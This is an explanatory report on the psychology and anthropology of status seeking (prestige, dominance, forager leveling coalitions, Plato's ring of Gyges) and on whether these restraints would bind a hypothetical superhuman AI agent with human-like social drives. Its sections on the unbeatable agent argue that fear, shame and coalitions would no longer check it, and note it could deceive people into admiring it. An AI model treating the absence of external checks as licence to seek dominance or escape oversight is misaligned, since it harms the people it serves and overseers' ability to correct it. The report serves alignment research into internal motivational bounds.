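# Why human status competition stays bounded, and whether the same bounds would hold a superhuman agent

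## Status, the drive for it, and the superhuman agent

Status is the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that a person receives from others. Differences in status seem to arise wherever people live or work together, and people with high status get more attention, more say in joint decisions and better access to whatever is scarce. The status drive is the motivation to gain and keep high status.

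Few people pursue status as far as they could. Rivals combine against those who claim too much, bodies tire and grow old, and many people seem to lose interest or feel uneasy well before they reach the top. These restraints developed among creatures of roughly similar strength, none of whom could defeat all the others together. Researchers in AI safety now ask which of them would still work on an artificial agent that had human-like social drives and that no human or group of humans could beat at anything.

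### Status, power, wealth and belonging

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, treat status as one side of an exchange. People defer to someone who seems able and willing to help them reach their own goals. A nervous speaker who asks a gifted colleague for advice gives respect in return, which makes the colleague more inclined to help again. People who keep their skills to themselves gain little status. Because deference depends on what others believe, a confident person can gain status for an ability he does not have.

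What earns status varies from place to place. Redhead and Power (2022), in *Social hierarchies and social networks in humans*, cite hunting skill in many hunter-gatherer societies, oratory where people must coordinate their work or defence, and wealth among many herders and farmers. Some of these standards may be little more than convention. A person also belongs to several hierarchies at once, and can be a respected foreman at work but the least regarded member of the family at home.

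Unlike status, power is the ability to influence people by controlling resources or by punishing them. A powerful person can get his way even when others resist, but deference given under threat is not status. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who got his job through nepotism and whose subordinates obey him but do not respect him.

Wealth can bring status where people value it, but only to someone who has more than those around him, and in some groups it has no effect on status. In 1954, the sociologist Herbert Shepard described a university research group in which standing depended on technical ability and had no connection with income. Belonging means being liked and accepted by others and, unlike status, involves no ranking. Someone can treasure a friend without looking up to her, and a group can be fond of a member whose opinion it never asks for.

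### Two routes to high rank

Rank is a person's place in a social order, however they came by it. Dominance is high rank held through force, threat or fear. A boy has dominance if he gets the swing because the other children expect him to hit them otherwise. Prestige is high rank that others freely grant to someone they admire for skill, knowledge or generosity, such as an experienced mechanic whom apprentices follow around the workshop. Some writers call both status, but status here includes prestige but not dominance by itself.

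In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich explain dominance with the Hawk-Dove game, a model that biologists have used since the 1970s. Two animals meet over a resource worth V, and each can fight for it or try to share it peacefully. Two peaceful animals get V/2 each, while a fighter takes all of V from a peaceful opponent. When two evenly matched fighters meet, the winner takes V and the loser loses C through injury, so each can expect (V − C)/2. If C is greater than V, fighting cannot take over the population, which settles at a mix where a fraction V/C of the animals fight. Animals can do better if they can tell who is stronger or remember who won last time, because the weaker one then gives way and both avoid the fight. When this is repeated across a group, it produces a pecking order.

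Prestige needs a different explanation, because nobody forces the apprentices to admire the mechanic. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White offered one in 2001. Humans depend heavily on knowledge they learn from each other, and some people have much more of it than others. Learners therefore compete for the company of the best people to learn from, and defer to them in exchange for access. People approach prestigious individuals and try to copy them, whereas they fear and avoid dominant ones.

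Zeng and colleagues argue, against some psychologists and anthropologists, that dominance still matters in our species. Part of their evidence is that infants of six to ten months, who have had little chance to learn their society's customs, already expect the larger or stronger of two parties to get its way. Zeng and colleagues also show how easily prestige can lead to dominance. An admired leader attracts followers, who can help him punish the disloyal and threaten outsiders. Prestige can also bring wealth or office, and with them control over what other people need. A leader may therefore become able to enforce a high rank that others first gave him freely.

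### Is the status drive a basic human motive?

Theorists have long disagreed about this. Abraham Maslow counted the desire for reputation and esteem among the innate human needs in 1943, but several well-known lists of basic motives leave status out. Anderson and colleagues tried to settle the matter by asking what any motive must do to count as fundamental, and then checking the desire for status against the answer. They took four criteria from earlier theories of motivation:

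- Satisfying the motive, or failing to, must affect long-term well-being and health as well as passing moods.
- The motive must direct attention, feeling and behaviour across many kinds of situation.
- People must want its object for its own sake, and not merely as a means to satisfy some other motive.
- It must operate across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, though it may be stronger in some people than in others.

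The authors derived nine predictions from these and tested them against experiments, surveys, health research and studies of organisations. They left out research on dominance, remarking that few if any scholars have proposed a basic human need to gain influence through fear. Their case therefore concerns respect and prestige, and provides little evidence about whether people want to be feared.

There is plenty of evidence linking status to well-being. Across studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people with higher status in their group were happier and more satisfied with their lives. The average standardised coefficient was 0.45, which is substantial for psychology. In one project that followed business students from their course into jobs, students became happier if they gained respect in the move and less happy if they lost it. The psychologist Sheldon Cohen exposed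 106 people to a cold virus and quarantined them for five days. Participants who had placed themselves lower on a ladder of community standing were more likely to develop an infection.

Much of this evidence is correlational, and the ladder relies on self-report, so people who are already unwell or unhappy may rate their own standing lower. Experiments provide some evidence that feeling higher in status improves well-being. When researchers induced this feeling by having participants imagine an encounter with someone less respected, the participants afterwards reported greater well-being. However, this intervention is mild and brief, and very different from a change in someone's actual position.

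The behavioural evidence is more varied. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a grander job title. Players in laboratory games contribute more to a common fund when others can see what they give. A meta-analysis of 208 stress experiments found that cortisol, a stress hormone, rose more than three times as much when other people might judge the participant's performance badly as when tasks lacked that threat. Margo Wilson and Martin Daly found that many of the conflicts between men that led to killings in Detroit began over something trivial, such as whose turn it was at a pool table, where backing down would have meant losing face.

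The third criterion brings in a rival theory. Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary proposed in a 1995 article that humans have a basic need to belong, and on that view people might seek status only because they hope others will like and accept them. *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging* (Leary and Gabriel, 2022) describes the article's influence. An experiment by Leary and two colleagues counts against this explanation of status seeking. They gave participants invented reports of how many group members had chosen them as leader and how many wanted them in the group. Each report affected self-esteem separately, and the leadership votes still had an effect after the researchers controlled for how accepted participants felt. Anderson and colleagues found the same pattern in every study they reviewed that had measured both status and acceptance. They also noted that people boast and refuse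 to ask for help, which may protect their standing but does little to make others like them.

They concluded that the desire for status is fundamental. The weakest part of their case is the claim that the desire is universal. They call the cross-cultural research "scant", and its most impressive study, a survey by Louis Tay and Ed Diener of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, did not measure rank. Feeling respected was associated with greater well-being in every region, but the survey measured respect by asking whether people felt that others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something, and a person who outranks nobody can answer yes to both. Other studies did look at rank, in firms or in local incomes, but they came mainly from industrial countries, and a high position in a firm brings pay and control over one's work as well as esteem.

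There is good evidence that people nearly everywhere want others to respect them, but thinner evidence that people everywhere want to stand *above* others. The difference matters for any account of restraint, because everyone in a group can be respected at the same time, while only one person can hold the top place. Researchers still disagree about whether the status drive is fundamentally competitive and whether anything satisfies it.

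### Why most people stop short of the top

Most people do not keep seeking higher status for as long as they could. They turn down promotions, leave the committee after one term, or become the best cook on the street and never think of opening a restaurant. This is puzzling if Anderson and colleagues are right, because a motive that affects health, directs attention and can even lead to killing ought to push people upward for as long as there is anywhere higher to go.

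Status competition stays bounded partly because a hierarchy has few places at the top, so most people who want one will not get it. This scarcity doesn't explain why so many people stop trying or never try. The existence of many separate hierarchies explains a little more, since someone with a good position in one can neglect the others.

In a laboratory study described in the 2015 review, 88% of participants said they would prefer the highest or second-highest rank in a task group. When the same researchers asked about groups people actually belonged to, such as workplaces, sports teams and volunteer organisations, 55% wanted to be at or near the top. These were different studies, and the gap could have several causes. One plausible explanation is that high rank in a laboratory has almost no drawbacks, whereas in a real group it brings work, resentment and the risk of losing it publicly.

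In later experiments from the same project, participants chose a lower rank when they believed the group expected it of them. Anderson and colleagues conclude that these people took the lower rank because they felt obliged to, not because they preferred it. If so, they still had the drive for status, but obligation overrode it. A person may feel obliged because he fears what the group will do if he reaches too high, or because he thinks it wrong to take more than his due. Both motives lead to the same choice, but only the second would still restrain someone who had nothing to fear from the group.

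### The superhuman agent

That is why this report considers an agent to whom nobody can do anything. A "superhuman agent" here is an artificial agent that can win any contest against any human or alliance of humans, including contests of argument, bargaining, deception, planning and physical force. No such agent exists. Computer programs have been superhuman at the board game Go for years, but Go is a single contest with fixed rules. The definition doesn't specify what the agent wants, so it need not be hostile or care about status at all.

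The superhuman agent is a thought experiment that removes an assumption behind nearly all human social life, that fighting others is risky. In the Hawk-Dove game, an animal gives way because it might lose more by fighting than the prize is worth. An agent that always wins, with little loss to itself, has no such reason to give way. Anything that still restrained it would have to come from something other than its opponents' strength.

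The question matters in practice because some researchers are considering whether to give artificial agents human-like social drives. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studies "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a hypothetical general AI that learns as the human brain does, with a reward function in place of innate drives. The reward function is the part of the program that marks outcomes as good or bad, much as hunger and pain do for an animal. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes argues that such a system would have no human-like concern for approval unless its programmers wrote one into that function. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines researchers who already have a powerful and callous system of this kind and ask him what to write in its reward function. To answer them, someone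 would first have to work out how human social instincts operate. Byrnes gives that research programme his highest priority rating in the concluding post of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*.

One of the drives he has in mind is what he calls Approval Reward, an innate reward people get from believing that someone they like or admire thinks well of them. It is strongest when that person is present and visibly pleased, and weaker when people only imagine the person's approval.

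In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes traces several kinds of behaviour to this single reward, including helping people, following social norms and seeking prestige. He attributes the pursuit of dominance mainly to a separate drive. The account is speculative, and Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has yet identified the groups of brain cells it depends on. He writes in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that he does not necessarily want AGIs to seek status. But if norm-following and prestige-seeking share a source, programmers might find it hard to give an AGI the first without the second.

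## How to tell an external bound from an internal one

A bound is something that stops status striving short of where the status drive alone would take it. An external bound works through what other people can do to the striver, a bodily limit comes from energy, fatigue, ageing or death, and an internal bound lies in the striver's own motivation and would work even if nobody could resist. A mayor who steps down after two terms may be afraid that her rivals are about to unite against her, which is an external bound, or she may be tired, which is a bodily limit. She may also have had all the attention she wanted, or feel that nobody should run a town for so long, which are both internal bounds. An observer can't tell which of these reasons applies, because she steps down in every case.

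### Four terms

It helps to write the choice down as an economist might. Suppose a person can aim for various levels of status, and call the level *s*. He chooses the *s* that makes this expression as large as possible:

*v(s) − c(s) − p(s)L(s) − g(s)*

- *v(s)* is what that level of status is worth to him.
- *c(s)* is the bodily cost of reaching and holding it, in effort, stress, injury and years of a limited life.
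- *p(s)* is the probability that others notice him reaching too high and manage to punish him, and *L(s)* is what he loses if they do. Multiplied together, they give the expected punishment.
- *g(s)* is the discomfort he feels at being above others, whether or not anyone objects.

He stops climbing when the next step up would add more to the three costs combined than to *v*. The table gives invented numbers for a member of a fishing cooperative.

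| Position he aims for | *v* | *c* | *pL* | *g* | All four terms | Only *v − g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Committee member | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Chair | 18 | 4 | 4 | 1 | **9** | 17 |
| Chair for life | 24 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 2 | **20** |
| Unquestioned leader | 28 | 9 | 30 | 9 | −20 | 19 |

With all four terms in place, he does best as chair. If he could win every contest, *p* would be zero and the size of *L* would no longer matter, because catching and punishing someone are contests too. If he also had no body, *c* would be close to zero (a computer still needs electricity). Only *v* and *g* would remain. He would then aim to be chair for life, and only his discomfort would keep him from the top position.

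If the discomfort were half as strong, punishment and effort would still stop the ordinary fisherman at chair. The unbeatable fisherman would go to the top, where he would now score 23.5, against 22 for chair for life. A weak internal bound can therefore look strong while other bounds provide most of the restraint. *v* could also stop him without *g* if it levelled off, so that more status added nothing he wanted.

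The expression simplifies a good deal, since few people calculate like this and the terms can affect each other. It also doesn't specify how to treat people who can't punish a striver but refuse to admire him. Their refusal belongs under *v*, because it puts the status he wanted out of reach. Even an unbeatable agent could not get real admiration by force, but it might deceive people into admiring it for qualities it lacked.

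### Three questions

Nobody can measure these four terms for a real person. It is easier to take a particular restraint and ask:

1. Would it hold if nobody could detect or punish the act?
2. Would it hold if effort and age cost nothing?
3. Would it last through years without correction by others?

The first question sets *pL* to zero, and the second sets *c* to zero. The third is needed because the expression describes a single choice and treats *g* as fixed. But a person's sense of what would be too much may depend on friends who tease her and colleagues who argue back, and it may fade once they stop. A restraint has to pass all three tests to hold a superhuman agent for long.

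### The ring of Gyges

The first question comes from the second book of Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), written about 2,400 years ago as a conversation led by Plato's teacher Socrates. The subject is justice, but much of the discussion applies to ethics in general, as Spencer Case notes in *Why be Moral?* (2022).

Plato's brother Glaucon describes a view that he says he hears everywhere but does not hold. On this view, the best thing in life is to do wrong and get away with it, and the worst is to suffer wrong with no means of revenge. People too weak to count on the first or avoid the second agree neither to do wrong nor to suffer it, and they call this agreement justice. A man strong enough to do as he liked would be mad to join it.

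To support this, Glaucon tells of a shepherd in Lydia, an ancestor of Gyges. An earthquake opens the ground where his flock is grazing, and in the chasm he takes a gold ring from the hand of a larger-than-human corpse. Later, sitting among the other shepherds, he happens to turn the ring's setting towards his palm, and they begin to talk as if he had left. He tries it several times to make sure the ring makes him invisible. Then he gets himself chosen as a messenger to the king, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

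Glaucon asks his listeners to imagine two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He predicts that both would steal, kill and sleep with whomever they pleased, and he concludes that people act justly only under constraint. In the expression, the ring reduces *p* to zero, and Glaucon claims that *g* was already zero.

Glaucon then adds a second test. A man with a reputation for justice receives honours and gifts, so an observer can't tell whether he cares about justice or about the rewards. Glaucon therefore gives the just man a lifelong reputation for the worst injustice, for which he is tortured and executed, and gives the unjust man a reputation for perfect justice. This test is especially relevant to status because modesty often wins admiration. A man who is modest for that reason is still pursuing *v*, and would boast if that worked better.

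Another brother, Adeimantus, comes close to the second question. He argues that people who condemn injustice mostly do so because they are old, timid or weak, and that they commit it as soon as they get the power. He also complains that fathers recommend justice to their sons only for the reputation it brings. If they had taught that injustice harms the person who commits it, each man would be "his own best guardian" and nobody would need to watch his neighbours.

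Socrates gives his main answer in the ninth book of Plato's *Republic*, where he compares the soul to three creatures grown together inside a human shape: a large many-headed beast, a smaller lion and a still smaller man. The beast stands for the appetites, the lion for anger and the love of honour and victory, and the man for reason. Someone who profits from injustice feeds the beast and the lion and starves the man, who then has to go wherever they drag him. This harm happens inside the wrongdoer, so it occurs whether or not anybody sees the act. In the tenth book, he concludes that the soul ought to do justice with or without the ring of invisibility.

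Glaucon used the story of the ring to predict what people would do, but Socrates is explaining why they would be wrong to do it. Both could be right, because an argument that appetites shouldn't rule a man won't stop one whose appetites already do.

Part of the case against tyranny also depends on danger from outside. Plato has Socrates imagine a god carrying off a rich man, with his family and fifty slaves, to a place where no free man can help him. The man would be terrified that his slaves would kill him and would soon be flattering them, and Socrates thinks a tyrant lives in much the same way. An agent that nobody could harm would have no such fear, although Socrates' other charge, that a tyrant's desires are never satisfied, might still apply to it.

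Socrates is most helpful on the third question. He thinks people are best off with a wise ruler within themselves, and second best with one imposed from outside. In his view, adults are right to control children until they have set up such a ruler in them, and should then leave the children free. But he also holds that punishment tames the beast, that a wrongdoer who escapes detection gets worse, and that a tyrant becomes more tyrannical the longer he rules. If that is right, a ring would gradually damage anyone who used it to do wrong, by removing the correction that might have improved him.

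### Fear, shame, habit and an imagined audience

A restraint that consists of fear is an external bound, however deeply the person feels it, if the fear would go away when the danger did. Fear of punishment generally meets this test, because it is roughly a person's own estimate of *pL*. The shepherd went straight to the palace once he had tested his ring. Fear can be mistaken, and it can outlast the danger for a while, but someone who becomes sure that nobody can hurt him has little reason to go on being afraid.

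Shame is similar, although it feels more like conscience. Daniel Sznycer reviews research on pride, shame and guilt in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* (2019). He argues that shame felt in advance forecasts how much less others would value the person if they learned of the act, scaled by the chance that they would find out. In studies in the United States, India and Israel, some participants rated how ashamed they would be of things such as stinginess or bad table manners, and others rated how badly they would think of someone else in the same position. The two sets of ratings matched closely even though the groups never communicated, and later research found the same pattern in 15 small-scale societies.

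Those studies concern how strongly others would disapprove, while another experiment that Sznycer describes concerns the chance of being found out. It used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. When players moved one after the other, a second player who cheated had no excuse, and making selfish people feel ashamed led them to cooperate more. When both moved at once, a player who cheated could claim that he had only been afraid of being cheated himself, and shame did not have this effect. At least in selfish people, then, shame seems to do less to prevent cheating when they have an excuse for it.

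Habit can pass the first test and fail the third. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval work as reward and punishment, and that groups have passed on norms this way since early in human history. Someone trained this way may keep waiting his turn when nobody is watching. But behaviour that depends on reward and punishment can weaken when they stop, so a habit may be an external bound that fades slowly. How slowly depends partly on whether the person ever tries anything else. Someone who never takes more than his share doesn't discover that he could do so safely. An agent that liked to experiment would find out sooner.

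People also restrain themselves by imagining how others would see them. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara treat the pride someone feels when considering an act as the mind's estimate of how much more others would value him for it. Real onlookers seem to have a stronger effect than imagined ones. In an experiment at the University of Amsterdam, participants watched videos of themselves performing, either alone or with an audience. Participants of all ages felt more embarrassed and showed more signs of blushing when others were watching.

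An imagined audience can restrain someone in two ways. A politician who pictures tomorrow's headlines is estimating *pL*, and will relax if she learns that no journalist can find out. A man who turns down an honour because his late father would have thought it vain expects nothing from his father, so secrecy makes no difference to him. This second kind of restraint passes the first test but may not pass the third, because people presumably learn from real companions what to imagine. After twenty years among flatterers, the man may imagine a less demanding father.

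### Where a restraint came from and what keeps it working

Biologists distinguish ultimate causes, which explain through evolutionary history why a behaviour exists, from proximate causes, which explain how it works in the living animal. The classic statement is Ernst Mayr's *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), which uses the example of a warbler that left New Hampshire for the south on the night of 25 August. The ultimate causes were that warblers eat insects and would starve there in winter, and that the species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right signals. The proximate causes were the shorter days and a cold air mass that had arrived that day. On this account, a warbler with enough insects for the whole winter would still prepare to leave when the days grew shorter, because hunger does not trigger its migration.

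Researchers have argued over how to apply the ultimate-proximate distinction to human behaviour. In *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) insist that a proper understanding needs both kinds of explanation. They accuse supporters of "strong reciprocity" of presenting a proximate motive as if it explained why cooperation evolved. Strong reciprocity is the idea that people cooperate and punish cheats even at a net cost to themselves. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* replies that its supporters do keep the two kinds of explanation apart, and look to the joint evolution of genes and culture for the ultimate one. Both sides treat strong reciprocity itself as proximate.

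Customs can likewise begin for one reason and continue for another. In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, a reader objected that Approval Reward might sustain the punishment of norm-breakers but could not have started it, since at first nobody would have known that punishing earned approval. Byrnes suggested that it starts with ordinary clashes, such as two sisters getting angry with each other because they want different dinners. Everyone learns from these clashes that anger at a person shows dislike of what that person does. People can then get angry at a rule-breaker to show a friend that they share the friend's values.

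The three questions are about what keeps a restraint working now, so answering them from the restraint's origin can mislead. Guilt is an example. In Sznycer's account, our ancestors depended on relatives and friends, and lost out when they gave too little weight to the welfare of people who mattered to them. Guilt evolved to correct this. That social origin doesn't show that guilt is an external bound, or that an agent with no need of friends would be free of it.

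But a person feels guilt when he recognizes that he has given too little weight to someone he values, and this requires neither an observer nor a threat. Sznycer reports that guilt, unlike shame, arises reliably even when only the wrongdoer knows what he did. In his example, a person who would feel both guilt and shame about infidelity might refrain, while a person who would feel only shame might be unfaithful and hide it. By the first test, guilt is an internal bound, whatever it evolved for. The opposite mistake is to count shame as internal because it hurts in private.

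Guilt can act as a bound only if it deters people before they act, and Sznycer notes that nobody has yet tested whether anticipated guilt tracks harm the way anticipated shame tracks disapproval. Guilt also covers less than a general dislike of being above others would. It arises mostly in close relationships, so someone competing for status might feel terrible about pushing past a friend but not about pushing past many strangers. It can also lead people to compensate a victim at a third person's expense.

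Guilt may also weaken with power. In Sznycer's account, how much one person values another depends partly on what the other can give and what harm he can do. Someone who needs nothing from other people and can't be hurt by them would therefore have less reason to value them. He might still feel guilty whenever he wronged a person he valued, but he might value fewer and fewer people.

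## Coalitions that bring down people who claim too much

People who could not stop a bully on their own can often stop him together. Leveling is group action against a member who claims or takes too much, and it ranges from joking at his expense to killing him. It is an external bound because it depends on what other people can do to him. The richest evidence comes from foragers, who live by hunting and gathering. In many of their small nomadic bands, no man can give orders to another.

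The anthropologist Christopher Boehm offered the best-known explanation of this in a 1993 article and his 1999 book *Hierarchy in the Forest*. He was trying to solve a puzzle that his colleague Bruce Knauft had posed in 1991. The great apes have marked hierarchies, and so do chiefdoms and kingdoms, but nomadic foragers seem to have lived without rulers for a very long time in between. It would be odd for a species to lose its tendency to form hierarchies and then recover it so quickly after the invention of farming.

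Boehm argued that people never lost the inclination to dominate. Foragers have it as much as anyone else, but they also hate being dominated, and together they are stronger than any one member. He called the result a "reverse dominance hierarchy" because the ordinary members dominate those who would otherwise dominate them.

### From shared dislike to killing

Most men in a band would lose a struggle for the top place, so each of them does better if nobody rules than if he competes to rule. This is close to the bargain that Glaucon describes in Plato's *Republic*. The common interest supports a code, known to everyone in the band, that a leader should be generous, calm and modest. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, a boastful or arrogant person cannot become a leader. Arapaho chiefs in North America hated having to be humble at home, so their modesty was evidently imposed by others.

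The code mainly protects adult men. When a visiting scientist asked about chiefs among the Ona of Tierra del Fuego, a man named Kankoat said they had many: "The men are all captains and all the women are sailors." Husbands in many bands have some authority over their wives. Boehm thinks a band would also act against a woman who tried to gain power over other households, but most of his cases concern men.

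Members of a band keep track of each other's behaviour and discuss it in private. Boehm likens the result to a dossier on each person. Everyone knows they may be gossiped about, so most people are careful. Private talk also lets people find out that others share their complaint before anyone makes it openly. If someone keeps offending, the group can turn to stronger measures.

| Sanction | A case from Boehm's survey |
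|---|---|
| Ridicule | The !Kung may call a man who puts on airs "Big Chief". |
| Disobedience | The Arapaho let one leader keep his title but ignored him whenever he tried to assert himself. |
| Ostracism | The Aranda of Australia sent an older man away for several weeks after he tried to take over other people's ritual rights. |
| Removal from office | The Assiniboin of North America could overthrow a chief for meanness. |
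| Desertion | The Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent. |
| Killing | Aboriginal groups in Arnhem Land killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. |

The American anthropologist Jean Briggs gave one of the fullest accounts of a mild sanction, which she experienced herself. She lived as an adopted daughter among the Utku, an Inuit group who regarded any anger as dangerous. She once threw a knife into a pile of fish because slush had fallen into her typewriter, and her visitors left at once. Later, visiting sportsmen ruined one of the band's two canoes and asked for the other, and Briggs told them heatedly that the Utku depended on it. After that, the Utku stayed polite but visited her less and less. They grew warmer when she controlled her temper for a while and withdrew again when her frustration showed.

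This went on for months, until the Utku learned that she had been angry on their behalf. Boehm points out that she had also spoken for the whole band without its agreement, as a would-be leader does. Nobody threatened her, but the treatment hurt because she had almost no one else to talk to. Someone who had other company, or didn't need any, could have ignored it.

Killing is the last resort. According to Boehm, it happens when people are too afraid of someone to criticize him, usually because he has killed more than once or they fear his sorcery. The band agrees on the killing and often asks one of the man's own relatives to carry it out, so that no other family becomes a target for revenge. His 1993 article, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, also mentions a Yaruro chief in South America who was killed for making his own deals with outsiders.

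The danger of killing a feared man depends a good deal on the method. Hadza men in Tanzania own weapons that can kill large game, and a man can use them to kill someone he fears at little risk to himself, by ambushing him or attacking while he sleeps. When a !Kung group attacked a repeat killer in broad daylight without much of a plan, other people became casualties too.

### How good the evidence is

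Boehm began his survey at Harvard's Tozzer Library in 1981, and it covered farmers and herders as well as foragers. He searched for reports of ordinary members using sanctions to stop someone from controlling them. He also looked for small societies in which one person held real authority, since these would count against his thesis. Useful reports were scarce, so he used whatever he could find rather than a representative sample.

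The survey shows that people on several continents have used similar sanctions, but not how often the sanctions worked or what proportion of would-be bosses got their way. Boehm suspects that ethnographers missed a lot of leveling, because much of it is subtle and because colonial governments interfered with executions. This is plausible, but it makes his account harder to refute, since he can attribute a lack of reports to poor observation.

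In a more systematic study, *Fiercely Egalitarian*, Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025) took 666 paragraphs about four African forager groups from a large database of ethnographies. They checked each for mentions of six leveling practices, such as sharing, moving camp and enforcing social norms, that help keep people equal. In three of the groups, the Mbuti, the Hadza and the San (who include the !Kung), people formed coalitions to suppress domineering members. These groups store little food and quickly share what they get. The fourth group, the Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania, own beehives and livestock that sons inherit from their fathers, and they used fewer leveling practices.

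Norm enforcement, which includes ridicule and ostracism, came up in 72% of the relevant paragraphs on the Mbuti but only 30% of those on the Okiek. These figures measure how often ethnographers wrote about norm enforcement, which may differ from how often it happened. Thomson and colleagues also picked African groups because earlier researchers had found them to be among the most egalitarian. Their first search, which used index terms for prestige and social stratification, covered foragers worldwide and mostly turned up descriptions of hierarchy. Leveling coalitions are therefore well documented in some forager societies, but not all foragers have them.

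### Equality as a by-product of self-interest

Two members of the same team, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), have since argued more broadly in *Egalitarianism is not Equality* that no society is equal in every part of life. The groups that anthropologists call egalitarian often have inequalities in physical condition, social connections, leadership, gender, age and knowledge, property, and number of children, and their members do not always prefer equal outcomes. They propose redefining egalitarian societies as those in which circumstances allow most people to secure their own resources, status and autonomy.

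On this view, people mostly look after themselves, and relative equality is the result. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden list six processes that contribute to it:

- People demand a share of what others have.
- They pool risks, so that a hunter who fails today can eat someone else's meat.
- They cut down those who claim too much status.
- They build reputations for being helpful.
- They make joint decisions by consensus.
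- They move away from people they dislike.

Boehm's coalition is still on the list, as the third item. His account already gave self-interest a large role, since his foragers act together to protect their personal freedom. The revision mainly weakens his claim that groups *deliberately* keep themselves equal. A family may leave a camp because they can't stand the leading hunter, and he loses followers even though they weren't trying to keep the group equal.

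The history of the !Kung suggests that the freedom to leave was important. Thomson and colleagues report that central leadership and differences in wealth emerged among !Kung who settled in one place. But leaving only helps if people can go somewhere the bully can't control. Demanding a share also gets harder if the owner can easily defend what he has. Most of the processes on the list, like coalitions, therefore depend on people being fairly close in strength.

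### Why a planned killing is cheap

Boehm's account of how bands get rid of tyrants doesn't explain why humans are so much better at it than other apes. Chimpanzees sometimes gang up on a member of their own community and kill him, yet they still live under alpha males. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, the primatologist Richard Wrangham (2021) argues that the difference is planning. Because humans can talk, they can agree in private on a victim, a time and a method. They can then strike when he is alone or asleep, before he can call on allies. His fighting ability hardly matters, so the killers run little risk. Wrangham holds that no other vertebrate kills this way.

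Wrangham also thinks these coalitions changed life for everyone, not only for bullies. A group that can safely kill its strongest member can kill any member, so it became dangerous to be stingy, cause trouble or even seem unlucky. People went along with the group to stay safe. Over thousands of generations, Wrangham argues, this favoured people who felt guilt and shame and cared about fairness. If he is right, coalitions helped to produce some of our internal bounds. Those bounds could still restrain a person who no longer had any coalition to fear, but an artificial agent would not inherit them.

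Boehm offered other reasons for the difference from chimpanzees, including moral outrage and better weapons. Wrangham replies that moral outrage can't explain how the killings began if the killings produced human morality. He also doubts that weapons were decisive, because he dates the change to about 300,000 years ago. People had sophisticated spears 400,000 years ago, and the earliest known arrows are far more recent than the change.

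The prehistoric part of this argument is much less certain than the part about risk. Wrangham acknowledges that nobody can measure how often people executed each other in the Pleistocene, the age of glaciations that ended about 11,700 years ago. He relies instead on signs that humans became tamer. When breeders selected foxes only for tameness, the foxes also developed other traits common in domestic animals. Early members of our species had shorter faces and smaller teeth than their ancestors, much as domestic animals differ from wild ones. People today also have aggressive conflicts within their groups a hundred to a thousand times less often than wild chimpanzees and bonobos do.

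Short faces can't show why human ancestors became tamer. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, compared nine explanations, including women's choice of gentler mates and the greater self-control that comes with larger brains. He rejected most of them because they didn't explain what stopped violent men from taking what they wanted. He preferred the hypothesis that language let people conspire against such men, but noted that its timing was speculative and that it was hard to test.

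The theory also has a gap. Followers may gain from a strong leader who contributes a lot to joint work, and nobody seems to have worked out exactly when they would do better to kill him. Wrangham assumes that they always benefit from removing a selfish leader if they can do it with little risk or effort. Even with this gap, the simpler point holds that a surprise attack by a group is far safer than an open fight. The Hadza and !Kung examples illustrate this without relying on evidence from prehistory.

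### How many people it takes

A simple model gives a sense of what numbers can do. In 1914, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester described battles in which every fighter can attack at the same time. Suppose that *n* ordinary people attack one strong fighter, and let *m* be the fraction of his strength that he has left, starting at 1. He disables attackers at a rate of *am*, and they wear him down at a rate of *bn*:

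*dn/dt = −am*  and  *dm/dt = −bn*

By Lanchester's square law, the quantity *bn² − am²* then stays constant throughout the fight. If it is positive at the start, he runs out of strength before they run out of people. Let *q = a/b* stand for his strength, so that an ordinary person has a *q* of 1. Since *m* starts at 1, the attackers win if *n² > q*.

A fighter with a *q* of 25 is an even match for five people and loses to six. Boehm estimates that an average nomadic band has about half a dozen adult hunters, so a band could just about defeat this fighter. A fighter with a *q* of 1,000,000 is an even match for a thousand people and loses to 1,001. If *n* attackers win, the square root of *n² − q* are still standing, which gives the losses below.

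| Strength *q* | Fewest attackers who win | Attackers lost | Attackers lost if twice as many attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 87 | 26 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 956 | 268 |

A coalition that is only just big enough suffers terrible losses even when it wins, so each member has a good reason to let the others go first. Surprise can greatly reduce the number of attackers needed. If the first blow cuts a fighter with a *q* of 25 to a fifth of his strength, the attackers need only *n² > 25 × 0.2² = 1*, so two people are enough. The conspirators Wrangham describes use surprise in this way.

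The strong fighter gains enormously if he can keep his enemies from gathering and fight them one at a time. Each duel then reduces *m²* by only 1/*q* of its original value, so it takes 26 people to beat a fighter with a *q* of 25, and more than a million to beat one with a *q* of 1,000,000.

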